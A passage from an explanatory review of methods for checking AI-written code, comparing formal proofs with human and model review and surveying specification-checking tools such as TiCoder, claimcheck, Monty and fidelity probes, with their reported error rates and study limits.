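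Three of the four bugs were included because verification work had exposed them, which biases the comparison towards proof. Other cases favour reading. Claude's review of the original design found a different bug, in a rule about which accounts may spend their reserve. People had also found it by reading the design, and the proof later exposed it. While looking for the array bug, Claude found a fault in a function that nobody had proved.

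An internal review also found that the software was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This did not violate the theorem about fees, because a network that cancels too many transactions can still collect its fees. category.xyz gives a property that would have ruled out the unnecessary cancellations, but the team formulated it after learning of the problem. According to the article, the sample is too small for firm conclusions, and newer models may have seen earlier proofs in training.

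### Finished proofs, attempted proofs and machine reading

Most of these successes came from something less than a finished proof, which limits their value as evidence for formal verification. An attempted proof can expose a fault even while someone is still writing the specification, but only a finished proof rules out the faults that the theorem covers.

Attempts can still be very productive. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. The project had produced 418 bug reports when the agents had finished only 16% of the interpreter and its libraries. About 55 of the reports describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter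 or corrupt its memory.

Andrews and Zhang attribute this to the precision that a proof requires. Whoever writes the proof has to state what a function does in every odd case, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. But the project had no comparison group, so the 418 reports don't show how many bugs the same agents would have found by spending the same time reading the code.

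An informal proof by a language model isn't checked by a proof checker, as the bogus argument about the Monad code illustrates. It is closer to the careful reading that Basili and Selby's readers did than to a Rocq proof. A model's reading is also a poor substitute for a person's. The model can read far more code without tiring, but a developer may know things about the users that aren't in any file. category.xyz suggests that a careful review might have caught the first bug in the table, the sender-only check, which Claude missed.

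### What a decisive comparison would need

None of these studies systematically compares human review with finished formal proofs on AI-written code:

| Study | People reading | Model reading | Formal proof | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Selby | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seven planted bugs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's logic bugs | No | Yes | No, informal only | Mostly older, human-written code |
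| category.xyz | Incidentally | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

A decisive comparison would use faults that models had made while working on real requests, because planted bugs leave out shared misunderstandings. Somebody would write the specifications before anyone knew what the faults were. The reviewers would know what the software was for and have a realistic amount of time. The researchers would record the hours people spent on each check, including writing the specification. The people who had requested the software would decide what counted as a fault. Some programs would be correct, to show how often each check raises a false alarm.

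The researchers would also have to publish the result for each fault, since totals don't show which faults more than one method found. With as few as 21 faults, one method would need a large lead before anyone could rule out luck.

Anthropic and Theorem's interpreter would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could give reviewers the version with the seven planted bugs, without telling them how many there are. They could then plant seven more mistakes, each in both the code and the specification so that the proof still succeeds, and count how many of those the reviewers find.

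## Trials of tools that help people check a specification

Someone who relies on a proof instead of reading the code still has to decide whether the specification matches what they want. Even experts get this wrong. Those who reviewed the VeriContest specifications left 60 postconditions too loose. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none repeat. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the answer should be [2, 3], but the empty list also meets both requirements. In the collection that included this specification, automatic tests exposed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed.

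Several groups have built tools to make this judgement easier, mostly by giving people something other than a formula to look at.

### From a single test to a full contract

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, uses the term intent formalization for translating a user's informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. One example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number. Another might want [1, 3, 4], with the 2 gone entirely. A typical language model writes code for the first reading without asking. For a user who wants the second, the specification could take any of four forms:

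| Form | What it contains | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | It runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | Each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every such number is in the result | The program checks the rule whenever it runs |
| Logical contract | The same kind of rule, in a language such as Dafny or Verus | A verifier proves it for every input |
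| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation designed for one type of task | A tool generates correct code from it |

The stronger forms are also harder to judge. Lahiri's code contract for this example rules out the unwanted reading, but it accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. The test in the first row rejects that list, though it covers only one input. Lahiri treats the four forms as complementary and suggests using tests to check postconditions.

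### Asking about one example at a time

Only the user can say whether a specification is right, so Lahiri wants each question to the user to settle as much as possible. TiCoder, which Lahiri and others introduced in 2022, uses small tests as its questions. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder picks tests on which the candidates disagree. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. In one test for the shared-elements request, the inputs [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" establishes, without reading any code, that the result should not contain repeats.

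In a controlled study published in 2024, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and their mental load was lower with the tool. Models were much weaker then and the tasks were short benchmark problems, so the gain may be different today. People find an example easier to judge than a formula; anyone at the shop can say that 3 boxes are too few for 17 items when each box holds 5.

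TiCoder asks that question only if the candidates disagree. Suppose it has five candidates, and each has an independent 50% chance of misreading the request as asking for full boxes. All five make this mistake about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the chance is 90%, all five make it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and TiCoder then doesn't ask. Candidates from the same model probably share a misreading more often than independent candidates would.

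Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use a similar question to choose between formal specifications. In their tool, Monty, a language model turns an English sentence about a piece of Java code into several formal versions. Monty then has a model describe each version in English and compare the description with the original sentence, clause by clause. In one example, the original sentence requires that after an insertion at a valid position in a list, the new element is at that position. One formal version wrongly leaves out insertion at the end of the list, and the comparison gives it a low score.

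Monty also tests each version against the code, but it doesn't rule out versions that the code fails to satisfy, because the code may be wrong. It keeps the best version that the code satisfies and the best one that it doesn't, and asks the programmer about a case where the two differ. In this example, the case is inserting an empty ("null") value. On one set of tasks, with a small model, Monty raised the share of its answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6%. But a program with access to the right specification answered in place of the programmer, so the trial shows only what Monty would achieve if the programmer answered every question correctly.

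### Translating a specification back into English

Another approach is to translate the specification into plain language. *New open tool*, an announcement by Fernanda Graciolli that her company, Midspiral, sent out on February 18, 2026, explains why a small team built *claimcheck* during a hackathon. Their AI could already prove that its code was correct, but what it proved could still differ from what they had wanted to guarantee, a difference they call the "intent gap". The announcement also promotes a forthcoming product with the words "Claude writes code correctly — guaranteed", which is hard to reconcile with the intent gap.

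The tool makes two calls to language models. The first model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the original requirement. The second, the judge, compares that description with the requirement and either confirms that they match or identifies the difference.

In one of the developers' examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array and return the rest. The contract reads:

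> requires a.Length > 0; ensures a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

In Dafny, the range on the left starts at position 0 and stops just before the last element. For [4, 8, 6], the contract therefore requires [4, 8], although the user wants [8, 6]. The mistake is easy to overlook because the formula looks much like the correct one, and Dafny will verify a program that makes the same mistake. The first model describes the result as all elements except the last. The judge compares this description with the user's request to remove the first element and disputes the match.

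According to the *claimcheck* documentation, the developers' first test had only 36 pairs of requirements and formal statements. Eight were deliberately wrong, so approving every pair would have scored 78%. The two-step method got 96.3% right, a single prompt that covered both steps got 86.1%, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, got 69.4%.

The test in the October 2026 paper has 3,234 pairs in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The developers made the faulty ones by damaging correct pairs. They also rewrote many correct specifications without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing that somebody had edited the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. For comparison, Sonnet also judged each pair in a single call, with the requirement and specification side by side and the same advice about harmless rewrites.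 The error rates below follow from the published scores:

| | Correct specifications wrongly disputed | Faulty specifications missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single call | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Dafny, two steps | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Lean, single call | 29.5% | 4.1% |
| Lean, two steps | 12.6% | 11.6% |

In Dafny, the two-step method raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer faults. In Lean, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed nearly three times as many faults. A missed fault is usually worse for someone about to rely on a proof, because a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it.

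Suppose a project has 1,000 Dafny contracts, of which 50 are faulty. At the two-step rates, the tool would dispute about 47 of the faulty contracts and 79 of the 950 correct ones. A person would have to examine 126 contracts instead of 1,000, and about three faulty contracts would remain among those the tool had confirmed. Real faults may be harder to detect than planted ones, since most of the faulty statements in the Isabelle and Rocq tests were the opposite of the requirement.

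A later version, which the package-security site Socket lists as *lemmascript-claimcheck*, works with LemmaScript, another Midspiral tool. The programmer writes the intended meaning in English next to the formal contract. In the documentation's example, a function is described in English as clamping a number *x* into the range from *lo* to *hi*. With a range of 1 to 10, an *x* of 12 should give 10, and an *x* of 5 should stay 5. The contract doesn't mention *x* and requires only that the result lie within the range, so a function that always returned *lo* would satisfy it.

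### Whether the translator brings the error back

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But if people read a model's translation of the specification instead of the specification itself, a mistranslation can mislead them just as a bad review of the code could. A model that has just processed the phrase "remove the front element" may also describe the formula that way even if the formula means something else.

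An experiment with *claimcheck* tested this second danger by showing the requirement to the model that writes the description. The tool then missed more faults in every language, by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, which at least doubled the share it missed in Dafny. Withholding the requirement therefore reduces the error. Showing the judge the formula along with the description also lowered the overall scores, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

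The benefit depends on the judge, however. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call scored between 92.2% and 95.6% (the mean of its success rates on correct and faulty pairs). Adding the translation step changed the score by less than a percentage point. In all four languages, the single call with Gemini also scored higher than the two-step method with Sonnet, so a better judge helped more in this test than separating the information. But the developers tried Gemini only in the variant where the judge also sees the formula, which was the weaker variant with Sonnet.

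They also cite a contrary result from a project called Mathesis, which compared the two approaches on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Translating back had a combined accuracy score (F1) of 0.65, against 0.85 for direct comparison. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, for all its calls, but the errors in the statements were ones that a model had actually made.

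Withholding the requirement can't correct a misreading of it, such as the earlier confusion between full boxes and boxes needed. The first model may correctly write that the function returns the number of full boxes, but a judge that misreads the shop's request in the same way will confirm the match. The shop's owner would probably notice that counting only full boxes leaves items unpacked, but only if they see the description as well as the verdict.

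A solver can replace the judge, as in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which tests the approach on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model formalises each rule, translates the result into English, and formalises that English without seeing the original. The solver Z3 then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. According to a separate language model, the English translation differed from the original 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed.

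A failed check is therefore a useful warning, but Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the two formal versions can be equivalent and both wrong. For the boxes, both versions could specify whole-number division, and Z3 would find them equivalent.

### Describing the code to its user

A tool can also describe the program itself, which helps users who have no specification. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) began by studying which bugs such a description could reveal. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt 148 difficult Python tasks and collected about 200 bugs from each model. Two experienced programmers then checked whether each bug was visible in a detailed English description of the code.

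Most of the bugs were visible (156 of 191 for DeepSeek and 169 of 203 for Claude). Underspecified prompts caused between 43.6% and 46.7% of these visible bugs. The request left something open and the model guessed, for example by dropping records that the user wanted to keep or by returning a default value instead of reporting an error. A proof would not expose such a bug if the model had written the same guess into the specification.

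The other 69 bugs, about one in six, don't show up in a description. Most concern details of Python and its libraries, such as the meaning of a function's arguments, the form of its result or its side effects. Even if the description includes the function call and its values, a reader needs to know the library to see that the call is wrong.

Their tool leaves less of the translation to a language model than *claimcheck* does. It works in four steps:

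1. Fixed rules turn the Python code into structured English, keeping its conditions, loops and calculations. A language model supplies the wording only where a rule would produce something unreadable, mainly for library calls.
2. A language model links each part of the request to the matching lines of the description and looks for disagreements, omissions and unrequested behaviour.
3. The user sees the suspicious lines with a question about each, and can accept the suggested change, keep the line or explain what was intended.
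4. Once the user has approved the description, the tool checks the library calls and searches for inputs that violate any approved assertions. The search has a limit, so a clean result is weaker than a proof.

The fixed rules partly address the objection about translators, because a rule works the same way whatever the request says. But Yuan and colleagues did not separately measure how faithful the descriptions are.

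Across two benchmarks and two models, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. A language model with access to a correct program played the user, so the simulated user was never unsure of the requirements. A tool that compares a request with a program is unlikely to raise a requirement that appears in neither, and this tool failed on some tasks for that reason. For example, one task asked the program to record deleted files in a log, and the hidden tests expected it to use a particular Python module that nobody had mentioned.

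In a smaller study with human participants, four experienced programmers and four people with little programming experience worked on eight tasks that the model had initially got wrong. Each person used four tools, including TiCoder, on two tasks each, so each tool had only 16 sessions. Participants rated the new tool highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it. It slowed them down on short tasks but compared better on long ones.

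The number of questions could become a problem. With GPT-5.4, the tool generated about nine questions per task on the general benchmark and 86 per task on a benchmark of financial programs, or roughly one for every four lines of code. Between a third and a half of the questions led to no change.

### Questioning a document and the code separately

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) studies old business software that a company wants to replace. The specifications are English documents that describe what the existing code does. A fidelity probe is a question about the program's behaviour and an answer taken from the code. A model answers the question from the document alone, and a separate model call compares the two answers.

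For example, a probe might be "What discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000?" The code gives 15%. If the document gives 20%, it contradicts the code and needs correcting. If it gives no discount for that order, it has a gap. A model then edits the document to fix these problems, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

For 15 programs from a credit-card application, seven rounds raised the share of matching answers from 58.7% to 88.5% on 911 questions withheld from the editing model. A model that only reread the code and revised the document reached 81.7%.

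Progress stopped because edits also introduced errors. Let *F* be the share of questions on which the document and the code agree, *π* the share of failing questions that a round repairs, and *r* the share of passing questions that it breaks. The gain is π(1 − F) and the loss is rF. They balance when:

> F = π / (π + r)

In the last round, on 13 of the programs, the edits repaired 37.3% of the failing questions and broke 2.9% of the passing ones. At those rates, repairs and breakages cancel out when about 93% of the questions pass, which is where the score for those programs had settled.

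An expert compared samples of the tool's work with the source code and found 119 of 120 reference answers correct. The verdicts on whether document and code agreed were less reliable, with 93 of 120 correct for the first version of the documents and 109 of 120 for the last. Human reviewers also confirmed that the edits were a weak point, since five of the 30 they checked had introduced false claims. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. The tool proposed 782 edits for the 13 programs over seven rounds. If one in six introduced a false claim, that would be about 130, though later rounds may have corrected some. Anyone who uses the revised documents should therefore review the edits too.

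Experts also disagreed about what counts as a fault. Of the 24 problems that the tool had reported, a majority of a five-person panel confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the panel tied on the other two. The panelists mostly agreed about data and business rules but were divided about screens and navigation, because nobody had settled whether the new system had to keep those.

The method scores the document against the code, so if the old program gives the wrong discount, a document with a perfect score records the wrong discount too. For new AI-written code, probes could help a person find out what the program does, but the person would still have to decide whether that behavior is correct.

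### What is left to the person

| Tool | What the person does | What can go unnoticed | People in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiCoder | Says whether small examples are right | A misreading that all the candidates share | 15 developers |
| *claimcheck* | Examines the disputed specifications | A mismatch that the judge confirms | None |
| Verifiable literate programming | Answers questions about lines of a description | A need that neither the request nor the code mentions | 8 users |
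| Fidelity probes | Reviews the edits and decides whether the behaviour is wanted | A fault that the document copies from the code | Experts who checked samples of the output |

TiCoder requires the least from its users, and its study gives the clearest evidence that people can do what a tool requires. But a few approved examples don't specify what a program should do on every input, and there is hardly any evidence from users on tools that handle full contracts. *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes specifications for existing programs, had 17 trained graduate students rate specifications for 14 functions. They rated its specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing its purpose. The ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a faulty specification, which even experts can miss, as those who labelled the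 shared-elements specification "strong" did.

The formal specifications in these trials were also short. The developers of *claimcheck* tested single contracts and theorem statements, and say they did not measure anything too long to read in one pass. At one question for every four lines, the roughly 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs would produce about 6,500 questions.

A summary of a long specification leaves less to read but can omit important details. Erata and colleagues measured this on an industrial system with about 480,000 lines of code. A detailed document agreed with the code on 85.7% of the probes, while a more abstract document derived from it agreed on only 42.6%, mainly because it omitted the behaviour being probed.
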